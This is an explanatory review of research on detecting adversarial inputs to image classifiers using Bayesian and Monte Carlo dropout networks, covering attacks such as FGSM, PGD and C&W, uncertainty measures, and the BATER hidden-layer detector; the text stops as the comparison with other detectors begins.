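# Bayesian neural networks for detecting adversarial inputs: do random weights reveal more in the hidden layers?

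## Adversarial inputs, hidden layers and networks with random weights

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that turn its input into its output, follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. As a result, its internal values vary slightly each time it processes the same image, while those of an ordinary network stay the same. Several research groups have tried to detect tampered images by measuring the spread of these internal values.

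### Adversarial inputs and the attacks that make them

An image classifier takes in a picture and gives each possible label a probability. An adversarial input is a picture that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong; a natural input is an unaltered one. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Given a natural image x with correct label y, find the change η that solves

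maximise L(f(x + η), y), with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Here f is the classifier, L is a loss that grows as the probability of the correct label falls, and ε, the attacker's budget, is the most that any single input value may change. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Feng and colleagues set ε at 8/255, so no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Other attacks limit the Euclidean length of the whole change or the number of pixels changed.

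*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the success of such small changes to the way their effects add up. Suppose a neuron multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who raises each value by ε where the weight is positive, and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, shifts the sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. With ε at 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.05, the sum moves by about 4.8, although nobody would notice the change to any one pixel.

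Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this idea to a whole network. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss. It then moves every pixel once, by the full ε, in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so high confidence does not show that an input is unaltered.

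Projected gradient descent (PGD), as described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), maximises the same loss in many small steps. After each step it moves the image back to the nearest point inside the allowed range around the original. Taking many steps makes it much stronger than FGSM.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. Their C&W attack minimises the squared length of the change plus a constant c times

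max( largest Zᵢ among the other labels − Zₜ , −κ ),

where the Z values are logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The constant c balances smallness against success, and a larger κ makes the attack hold out for a more confident mistake.

All three attacks follow a gradient, but a network with random weights has no single gradient to follow. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes the gradient in this case as a distribution. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out that an attack that relies on one sample of the randomness misestimates the true gradient, and its failure then makes the defence look strong. They instead average the gradient over many samples at every step. They examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven seemed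 strong because their gradients were unusable in this or a related way. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the average prediction, because that average is what the Bayesian network outputs. Averaging the losses of separate weight draws usually gives a weaker attack. (A weight draw is one set of weights sampled from the distribution and used for one pass through the network.) Suppose three draws give the correct label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. An attacker who pushes the last figure down to 0.001 nearly triples the average loss, from 0.84 to 2.37, but lowers the average prediction only from 0.63 to 0.60. The classifier still chooses the correct label, because the attack changed only a draw that was already wrong.

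Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. If the defence is random, this attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the particular draw the defender will make. *Adversarial Examples Detection With Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector. A detector-aware attacker, often called adaptive, knows both and tries to fool them together. A detector that does well in the gray-box setting can still fail completely against a detector-aware attack.

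### Hidden values

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds offsets, applies a simple function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. The results of every layer before the last are called hidden values. For example, a neuron with weights 0.5 and 0.3 and no offset that receives the inputs 1 and 2 has the hidden value 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. If the weights are random and a second draw gives 0.7 and 0.1, the same inputs produce 0.9.

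Hidden values are worth checking because an attack that makes a network classify a truck as "automobile" may still produce hidden values that differ from those of real automobiles. Li and colleagues note that detectors generally assume something like this, namely that adversarial inputs come from a different distribution than natural data. The definition of an adversarial input does not guarantee such a difference, and an attacker who knows which hidden values the detector checks can optimise those values too.

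Li and colleagues describe a layer by pooling all its values for one image into a single histogram, the hidden-layer output distribution. With a Bayesian network, they run the image through several times, drawing new weights each time, and pool the values from all the runs.

### How a network gets a distribution over its weights

Bayesian training starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights that holds before any data come in. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood, the probability that given weights assign to the training labels, and the result is the posterior:

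p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

To classify an image, the network averages its predictions over the posterior. Calculating the posterior exactly requires p(D), which is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Nobody can compute this integral for a network of any useful size, so researchers replace the posterior with a simpler distribution.

The usual replacement, and the one Li and colleagues use, is a Gaussian for each weight, independent of all the others, with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training then has to find the means and deviations that bring this approximation, q, as close as possible to the true posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two probability densities, which is zero only when they coincide. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, works through the step that makes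 this feasible. Writing out the divergence and substituting Bayes' rule gives

log p(D) = [ E_q log p(D | w) − KL(q ‖ prior) ] + KL(q ‖ posterior).

The left side does not depend on q, so any increase in the bracket reduces the last term by the same amount. Training maximises the bracket, which is the expected log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from the prior and contains only quantities that a computer can estimate.

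The balance between the likelihood term and the KL term sets the amount of noise in each weight. Random weights mostly hurt the fit to the data, so the likelihood term tends to shrink σ. The KL term counteracts this because it rises without limit as σ approaches zero. For a weight with mean 0 and a standard normal prior, it is 0 at σ = 1, 1.81 at σ = 0.1 and 4.11 at σ = 0.01. A weight that strongly affects the fit to the training labels therefore ends up with little noise, while a weight that hardly affects it keeps more. Noise of a fixed size added by an engineer does not adapt to each weight in this way, and any claim that *Bayesian* noise helps detection has to be based on that difference.

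Blundell and colleagues turned the scheme into a practical algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015). Each weight needs two numbers instead of one, which Li and colleagues consider a modest increase. But Valdenegro-Toro warns that training takes several times more passes over the data and that large models may fail to converge. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that common variational posteriors settle around one good solution and miss others that fit the data just as well, which makes the network look more certain than it should. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, comes closer to the true posterior but requires too much computation for large networks.

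A substitute that needs less computation uses dropout, a training technique that sets a random selection of hidden values to zero on each pass. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) leave it on, run the same input through the network T times and average the outputs. They prove that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximate posterior for a deep Gaussian process, a related probabilistic model. The random part of this posterior is a set of on-off switches. Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra parameters and works on networks already trained with dropout. However, the engineer normally picks the dropout rate, and Gillis and Trappenberg observe that this rate controls both the strength of regularisation and how much uncertainty the network reports.

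### Disagreement among draws

Once a network gives several predictions for one input, it becomes possible to ask whether they agree. The standard measure begins with entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all labels are equally likely. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The entropy of the average prediction splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + mutual information.

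The first part, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty within individual draws. The remainder is the mutual information, which comes from differences between the draws' predictions. The table shows this calculation for two draws and two labels.

| Prediction of draw 1 | Prediction of draw 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
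| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in each of the top three rows, so total entropy does not distinguish them. When the draws give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each is fairly confident in a different class. When both give (0.5, 0.5), the draws agree, the picture is ambiguous, and the mutual information is 0. A detector based on mutual information would flag the first case but not the second.

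The other rows show where mutual information is low despite a problem. Draws of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) favour different labels but produce only 0.020 nats. Gillis and Trappenberg report a similar criticism, that mutual information understates disagreement between vague but distinct predictions. The case where both draws are (0.01, 0.99) matters more for security. If an attack pushes every draw to the same confident wrong prediction, the mutual information is zero and the input looks ordinary. That possibility is a reason to compare the draws earlier, at the hidden values.

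### Distances between histograms, and scores for detectors

Li and colleagues compare hidden-layer histograms using the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which values must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two samples of equal size, this is the average absolute difference between values at the same position after each sample is sorted.

Suppose the reference sample {0, 1, 2, 3} represents the hidden values of natural training images. The sample {0.1, 1.1, 2.0, 3.2} differs from it by 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so the distance, which is the average difference, is 0.1. The sample {−1, 0, 3, 5} differs by 1, 1, 1 and 2, so its distance is 1.25. Its mean is only 0.25 from the reference mean, so most of the distance comes from its wider spread, which a comparison of means would miss.

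Sorting also discards which neuron produced which value. If four neurons give 0, 1, 2, 3 for one image and 3, 2, 1, 0 for another, the distance is zero, although every neuron's output has changed. A detector of this type responds only to the distribution of values in a layer's output.

A detector turns such distances into a score that should be higher for adversarial inputs. Its quality is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random natural one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three adversarial inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two natural ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the adversarial input scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUC is 0.83.

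The AUC averages over all thresholds, but an operator has to pick one, so the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is closer to practice. This is the share of adversarial inputs the detector catches when the threshold is set so that, for example, 1% of natural inputs raise a false alarm. Li and colleagues report it for false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Low false positive rates matter most when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are adversarial, a 5% false positive rate produces 4,995 false alarms, far more than the number of real detections even if the detector catches all 100 attacks.

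### Three ways random weights could help

The question is whether the hidden values of a network with random weights separate adversarial from natural inputs better than those of an ordinary network, and if so, which property of the network is responsible. Testing this requires two networks with the same architecture and training images, each attacked with a method suited to it, and the same detection rule applied to the hidden values of both. Li and colleagues conclude that the random network does separate them better, based on BATER, their detector that compares hidden-layer distributions across weight draws. Their reasons for expecting this involve three different mechanisms, which may not all be at work.

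Training with noise may change the representation. A network that has to classify correctly while its weights vary randomly will end up with different average weights than one trained without noise, and tampered images may then produce hidden values further from the natural ones. This kind of benefit would come from the average weights, so it would remain if an engineer switched the noise off after training and ran each image through once.

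Repeated passes may help detection simply by supplying more values per input. A layer of 512 neurons in an ordinary network yields the same 512 numbers each time an image goes through. Ten passes through a random network yield 5,120, and a fuller histogram should give a steadier distance. Some of that steadiness only offsets the noise from the random weights, which an ordinary network does not have. If this is the mechanism, detection should improve with the number of passes and then level off, and the noise would not have to come from a posterior.

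The spread of hidden values across weight draws may itself be a signal of tampering. Natural images resemble the training data, which constrained the weights that matter for them, so different draws should give similar hidden values. A tampered image may depend on weights that training left uncertain, and its hidden values would then vary more. Averaging each neuron's values over the draws would erase this signal. The posterior matters here because it determines which weights remain uncertain.

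A reported gain can also come from the attack. If the attacker estimates the gradient from one draw of the weights per step, the resulting images may be poorly optimized against the random network, which alone could make them easier to detect. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the gradients in PGD and C&W from several passes. Even then, attacking each network separately produces two different sets of adversarial images, so a difference in AUC may reflect the images as well as the networks.

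## Disagreement among dropout samples as a warning sign

The spread across weight draws is easiest to measure at a network's output, where each draw gives only a short list of class probabilities. Several groups tried this in 2017, mostly using dropout to generate random weights with little computation.

### Variance and density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that natural images fill only a thin region of the space of possible images, called the data manifold. An attack alters an image without changing what it shows, so the altered image probably lies off the manifold. Their detector looks for two signs that an image lies off the manifold.

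One is distance from the training images of the predicted class. They measured it in the last hidden layer with a kernel density estimate:

K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ).

Here φ(x) is the list of values in that layer for image x. The sum runs over all training images xᵢ of the class that the network predicts for x, and σ sets how fast a training image's contribution shrinks with distance. At σ = 1, a training image at distance 1 adds 0.37 and one at distance 3 adds 0.0001. A low total means the image does not resemble the training images of its predicted class. The estimate compares images neuron by neuron, so it keeps the information that a pooled histogram discards.

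The other symptom is disagreement. With dropout left on, they ran each image through the network T = 50 times and computed

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢ · ŷᵢ − ȳ · ȳ,

where ŷᵢ is the list of class probabilities from pass i and ȳ is their average. This equals the variance of each class probability, summed over the classes. Draws of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, draws of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) give 0.02, and identical draws give 0.

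Only U needs random weights. In an ordinary network U is always zero, while K takes a single pass.

The final decision came from a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the two measurements into a probability. Feinman and colleagues trained it on attacked versions of the training images. The harmless inputs included images with random noise as large as the attacker's change, so a detector that reacts to any disturbance would score badly. With all attacks combined, the AUC was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

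The table breaks down the CIFAR-10 results. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats the FGSM step many times. JSMA changes a few pixels, chosen for their effect on a target label. C&W here refers to a variant that limits the number of changed pixels.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Images whose uncertainty U rose | Images whose density K fell | AUC of the combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.72 |
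| BIM, stopped at the first wrong label | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.81 |
| BIM, continued well past it | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.95 |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.92 |
| C&W | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.92 |

The two BIM rows differ only in when the attack stopped. An image that has just crossed into the wrong class is near the decision boundary, where the dropout samples still disagree. After further steps the samples agree on the wrong label, and in 96% of cases the image's uncertainty is no higher than the original's. The AUC of 0.95 on this longer attack must therefore come mainly from the density estimate, which works just as well without random weights. The combined detector did beat either measurement alone, but the overall AUCs are weak evidence about how useful the dropout samples are.

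### One-step attacks on handwritten digits

Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, made a more direct comparison. The paper mainly presents a training method that penalises a dropout network for missing parts of the posterior. As a demonstration, they attacked such networks and an ordinary network on MNIST, all with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons.

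Under FGSM, the ordinary network gave wrong labels with high confidence once the attack shifted each pixel by 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1. The dropout networks also gave wrong labels, but the entropy of their average prediction over ten draws kept rising as the shift grew. Li and Gal then pushed images of the digits 1 to 9 towards the label "0" in 40 steps of 0.01. The dropout networks were still fairly uncertain at the end, and where they became confident, the images had started to look like zeros.

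That result favours dropout over fixed weights, but entropy does not distinguish draws that disagreed with each other from draws that were all undecided. The attacks were also crude. FGSM takes one step, and 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by 40% of its range, far more than is needed to fool an ordinary digit classifier. Li and Gal described the results as initial and noted that some attacks keep images close to the data by minimising the change.

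Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested a wider range of networks, but not a wider range of attacks. They trained four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, including Bayes by Backprop and Monte Carlo dropout, and attacked all four with FGSM. The attack was appropriate for a random network because it used the gradient of the average prediction over 100 draws. They measured entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of draws whose predicted label differs from the most common one. All three rose with the strength of the attack.

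Rawat and colleagues found that the uncertainty measures rose in much the same way under plain Gaussian noise as under adversarial changes. They took this as a sign that the networks treat adversarial inputs as points away from the training data, which fits the manifold idea. In practice, however, an alarm that responds equally to tampering and noise would also flag grainy photographs. Feinman and colleagues had found a clearer difference on MNIST, where 79.5% of their FGSM images produced more uncertainty than noise of the same size did.

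### An attacker who knows about the dropout

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, including both halves of the one by Feinman and colleagues. They ran the dropout half with 30 passes per image. On MNIST it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images while raising a false alarm on fewer than 1% of natural ones. When an attacker unaware of the detector used the stronger C&W attack, the dropout half caught 75% of adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

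They then designed an attack that took the detector into account, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. A revised attack succeeded 98% of the time, so the first result alone would have wrongly suggested that the defence was robust.

The attack did require larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average Euclidean length of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people notice it. On CIFAR-10, it grew about fivefold, but the images still looked untouched.

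The density half did worse. On CIFAR-10, the C&W images had a higher density than their originals 80% of the time. This contradicts the table above, where density fell for 92.4% of C&W images, but the two teams used different networks and different variants of the attack. Carlini and Wagner limited the Euclidean length of the change, while Feinman and colleagues limited the number of pixels changed. The density detector's results seem to depend heavily on such details.

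Of the ten detectors they tested, Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one they had not completely broken, and they called randomisation the most promising direction for future work. They argue that the attacker does not know which weights the defender will draw and so needs an image that fools the network under nearly all possible draws, which is about as hard as fooling a separately trained network that the attacker has never seen. This argument does not require the weights to come from a posterior. Any noise strong enough to vary the predictions would make attacks similarly difficult, though Carlini and Wagner did not compare dropout with other kinds of noise.

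An attacker may also want to raise uncertainty. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes perturbations that increase the entropy of a variational Bayesian network on ordinary MNIST digits. Under these perturbations, the network could barely tell digits from unfamiliar images, so a detector that relied on its uncertainty would raise many false alarms.

### Mutual information and its blind spots

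By this time different teams were using different measures of uncertainty, with little justification for any of them. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argued for mutual information. If adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold, they should fall where the training data left the weights poorly determined, which is what mutual information measures. Entropy is also high for unaltered but ambiguous inputs, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7.

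They checked this on MNIST by blending pairs of digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives two overlaid digits that together resemble no real digit. Blending inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them, gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend. Mutual information peaked for the overlaid digits and stayed roughly flat for the plausible ones, as expected.

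Smith and Gal also explained why the variance U that Feinman and colleagues used had worked. Replacing log p with its first-order approximation, p − 1, in the formula for mutual information gives exactly U. For the draws (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), U and mutual information are both 0.020. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), U is 0.32 and mutual information is 0.37. The approximation is much worse when the draws are confident. For (0.99, 0.01) and (0.95, 0.05), U is 0.0008 and mutual information is 0.0075. Since attacks tend to produce confident predictions, the choice between U and mutual information can matter.

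Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction, which is low when that prediction is confident. An attack that makes the average prediction confident therefore lowers mutual information too, even if the attacker does not know about the detector.

Dropout adds a weakness of its own, because it can leave the network confident about meaningless images. Smith and Gal compressed MNIST to two dimensions, turned each point on the plane back into an image and mapped the network's mutual information across the plane. The map looked sensible near the training data, but further away it had holes where the network gave nonsense images confident labels, including one shape it classified as a "2".

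They attributed the holes to the approximate posterior, which covers only one good solution, while other solutions may give different answers far from the data. To address this, they trained several dropout networks from different random starting points and pooled all the draws. Even a small ensemble filled some of the holes, although they warned that such an ensemble is not guaranteed to match the true posterior.

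*Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) later found a similar defect. In its experiments, dropout's uncertainty stayed roughly constant away from the data, unlike that of a Gaussian process or a Bayesian network. But switching to another Bayesian method does not guarantee reliable estimates. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports that the measured uncertainty of Bayesian networks changes with network size and training set size in ways that contradict the theory.

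### Cats, dogs and three errors

Smith and Gal's final experiment used photographs of cats and dogs instead of digits. They took a ResNet, a deep image classifier already trained on a large photo collection, and retrained only its last layer, with dropout before it. They ran each image through the network 20 times. The harmless inputs were natural photographs with and without added Gaussian noise.

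The comparison was well designed in one respect. The ordinary network and the dropout network had the same weights, and the only difference was whether dropout stayed on at test time. Any gain would therefore come from the draws and not from training with noise. These are the AUCs for changes of up to 10 on the 0–255 scale, where MIM is a version of BIM that accumulates momentum from step to step and FGM is the one-step attack:

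| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| FGM | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 |
| MIM | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 |

Only mutual information did usefully better than guessing, and only against attacks with many steps. Smith and Gal read this as support for their argument. The entropy figures are odd, though. An AUC of 0.069 means that the network was almost always more certain about adversarial inputs than about harmless ones. Flagging inputs with low entropy instead would give an AUC of 0.931, far above anything mutual information achieved. An attacker could evade that rule by settling for a less confident mistake, but its high score raises doubts about what the experiment was measuring.

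Feng and colleagues went through the published code and found three errors.

Batch normalisation rescales the hidden values inside a network. During training it uses the mean and variance of the images being processed together, and at test time it should switch to stored averages. Smith and Gal's code left it in training mode and processed natural, noisy and adversarial images in separate groups. Each image's hidden values then depended on other images of the same type, so the uncertainty score could carry information about the group. A detector in use would receive mixed traffic, so this information would not be available.

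The noisy images were also faulty. Their pixel values were on a 0 to 255 scale, shifted so that some were negative, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. Nearly every pixel became 0 or 1, so the noisy images all looked alike, and the network's mutual information on them was very small. They counted as harmless inputs, which made them easy for the detector to classify correctly. If half of the harmless inputs are clipped images that always score below the adversarial ones, and the detector does no better than chance at telling natural photographs from adversarial ones, the AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The best AUC Smith and Gal reported for mutual information was 0.73.

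The last error weakened the attack. A classifier's final step, the softmax, converts raw scores into probabilities, and standard attack software applies it automatically. The dropout network already produced probabilities, so the software applied the softmax twice. A prediction of (0.99, 0.01) becomes (0.73, 0.27), and the probability that the attack uses for the correct label never falls below 0.27. The loss flattens out, and an attack that stalls near the class boundary leaves images on which the draws disagree, as with the BIM attack that stopped early. This error probably did less harm than the others because, with only two classes, it shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign therefore goes wrong mainly when the numbers become too small for the computer to represent. With ten classes, the error can also change the gradient's direction.

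After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues measured selective accuracy. They rejected the most uncertain inputs first and checked whether accuracy on the rest improved, as it should if the rejected inputs are mostly adversarial. Accuracy stayed flat or fell, so detection was no better than chance, and mutual information did no better than entropy. More attack steps made the result worse. Feng and colleagues did not publish a corrected AUC, so nobody can say how much of the 0.71 each error accounts for. These results don't affect Smith and Gal's argument about ambiguous digits or their proposal to use ensembles, which they had not tried on the photographs.

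Mutual information also did poorly in a separate test. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) attacks a single network with FGSM and PGD, then compares how well several uncertainty scores separate the successful attacks from the originals. The scores based on disagreement did worse than both total uncertainty and the average uncertainty within draws. The paper calls this result surprising. Measures of disagreement should suit this setting, because the attacker never optimised against the other draws.

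Applied work still reports the original observation. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), the dropout uncertainty of a landmine classifier rises from 0.222 on an unperturbed image to 0.555 under the largest perturbation. The attacks were again FGSM and PGD, and they targeted the predicted label rather than the uncertainty.

### From the output to the hidden layers

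All of these disagreement scores use the network's output, which an attack also optimises. A hidden layer holds hundreds or thousands of values, and an attack on the label does not control most of them.

Looking at hidden layers is not enough by itself. Carlini and Wagner also tested a detector that Metzen and colleagues attached to the hidden layers of an ordinary network. It caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images. The best version they could train against C&W caught 81% of attack images and raised false alarms on 28% of natural images, even though the attacker made no attempt to evade it.

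The dropout experiments could not show whether random weights would improve on that. Feinman and colleagues applied dropout only after the last pooling layer, and Smith and Gal only before the final layer. The convolutional layers, which do most of the computation in an image classifier, therefore gave the same values on every pass. Rawat and colleagues trained some networks with random weights in every layer but recorded only the outputs. BATER, the detector by Li, Tang and colleagues, records the hidden values instead.

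## BATER: comparing hidden-layer distributions across weight draws

BATER runs an image several times through a network with random weights and compares the resulting hidden-layer values with those of training images from the predicted class. Li, Tang and colleagues introduced it in a 2021 preprint, *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, and published the journal version in 2024. Their motivation came from an experiment on CIFAR-10, in which they trained VGG16, a convolutional image classifier, with a Gaussian distribution for every weight and plotted histograms of three hidden layers for the class "automobile". In all three layers, PGD images misclassified as automobiles had clearly different histograms from real automobiles.

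### How BATER scores an image

The procedure has six steps.

1. The network predicts a class c for the image.
2. The image passes through the network B times, with a new weight draw each time. In a test on MNIST for the journal version, Li and colleagues found that four passes already gave good results.
3. At each chosen layer, BATER shortens the list of hidden values with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which the hidden values of training images vary most. BATER keeps only the image's coordinates along those directions, called its components.
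4. BATER pools the components from all B passes into one histogram for the layer.
5. It computes the 1-Wasserstein distance between this histogram and that of a small sample of training images from class c. This distance is the layer's dispersion score, dⱼ.
6. A logistic regression turns the scores of all the chosen layers into a probability that the image is adversarial.

The PCA step saves time. The first layer of VGG16 turns a CIFAR-10 image into 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 values, so without PCA, four passes would produce more than 260,000 values to sort for that layer alone.

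As an example of the last step, suppose BATER uses two layers and the fitted regression computes −4 + 3d₁ + 2d₂. An image with distances 0.4 and 0.3 gets −2.2, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.10. An image with distances 1.2 and 0.9 gets 1.4, or a probability of 0.80.

The regression can only learn such weights from examples of both kinds, so it needs attacked images. Li and colleagues trained it on 20% of each test set and evaluated it on the other 80% (2,000 and 8,000 photographs for CIFAR-10). They also dropped every attacked image that the network still classified correctly, so the reported figures cover only successful attacks.

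Li and colleagues expect natural images to have small dispersion scores, but the scores won't be zero, because BATER compares one image with a mixture of many. Suppose half of the training images in a class have hidden values near 0 and the other half have values near 2. The reference histogram then has two peaks, and every natural image of the class is about 1 away from it. A tampered image with half its values near 0 and half near 2 would be about 0 away, so it would look more typical of the class than any of the natural images. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much the images within a class differ.

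### What pooling discards

If BATER pooled the raw hidden values, swapping the values of two neurons would leave the distance unchanged. After PCA, such a swap can change the histogram, but swapping the values of two components still does not. For example, take a layer with two neurons, and suppose the two components are the sum and the difference of their values, each divided by √2. The hidden values (0, 2) become the components (1.41, −1.41), while the swapped values (2, 0) become (1.41, 1.41), which gives a different histogram.

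Pooling also discards which weight draw a value came from, and that loss matters more for understanding what random weights contribute. The table shows two images, each with two components and two draws.

| Image | Component A in draws 1 and 2 | Component B in draws 1 and 2 | Pooled values | Average variance across draws | Variance between component means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 |
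| Unstable | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 1 | 0 |

For the stable image, both draws give the same hidden values. For the unstable one, each component moves from one end of the range to the other between draws. The pooled values are identical for both images, so BATER gives them the same score.

The total variance of a pooled histogram is the sum of the last two columns. More disagreement among the draws widens the histogram, which BATER can detect, but so do larger differences between the components, and those would appear in a single pass through an ordinary network. A high dispersion score is therefore no evidence that the draws disagreed. Testing whether disagreement in the hidden layers reveals tampering would require computing the variance across draws separately, which the same passes would allow.

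The width of the histogram seems to matter. Li and colleagues found that the hidden values of PGD images misclassified as automobiles had a larger standard deviation than those of natural automobiles. They suspected that BATER responds mainly to this difference in PGD images, and they later used it to design an attack on the detector. If they are right, the standard deviation of each layer's hidden values might capture much of what the Wasserstein distance detects.

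### Choosing layers with examples of the attack

Some layers separate the two kinds of image much better than others. To find them, Li and colleagues fit a separate logistic regression to each layer's dispersion score. They measure each regression's AUC by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data, testing on the rest and rotating the parts. The final detector uses the layers with the highest AUCs.

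The best layers for detection depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that PGD images differ most from natural ones in layers near the output, whereas C&W images differ more in some layers near the input. This may be because C&W looks for the smallest change that fools the network, while PGD keeps raising the loss for as long as its steps and perturbation limit allow. Raising the loss this way would push the values closest to the output furthest from normal.

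The CIFAR-10 results for C&W and PGD thus come from two different detectors, each tuned on examples of the attack it was tested on. An operator doesn't know which attack to expect, and a detector that uses only layers near the output ignores the layers where C&W images stand out most.

The same caution applies to the tests with stronger attacks. Earlier detectors had failed when attackers raised κ, the confidence setting in C&W. Li and colleagues tried κ = 10 and κ = 20. On CIFAR-10, the share of attacks that BATER caught at a 1% false positive rate rose from 0.606 at κ = 0 to 0.998 at κ = 10 and 0.939 at κ = 20. On ImageNet-sub, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 143 classes, it rose from 0.146 to 0.896 and 0.642. On MNIST, it fell slightly, from 0.974 to 0.913 and 0.919.

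A rise makes sense, since a more confident mistake generally takes a larger change to the image. But the selected layers were also different for the high-confidence attacks, and Li and colleagues credit "proper layer selection" for the result. In the journal version they varied the strength of all three attacks. Of the 27 resulting AUCs, 24 were above 0.98 and none was below 0.92.

In the journal version, Li and colleagues also trained BATER on images from one attack and tested it on images from another, which is closer to an operator's situation. They report that it generalises. This is the best evidence that BATER doesn't merely memorise the marks of a particular attack. It's hard to reconcile with the layer selection, though, unless the layers chosen for one attack also carry a usable signal for the others. In describing the test, they don't specify whether they kept the layers chosen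 for the training attack or selected new ones for the test attack. If they selected new ones, the detector still had some information about an attack that was supposed to be new to it. All the attacks in the test also follow the classifier's gradient, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of attack.

### Comparison with four other detectors

Li and colleagues compared BATER with four earlier detectors in the gray-box setting.

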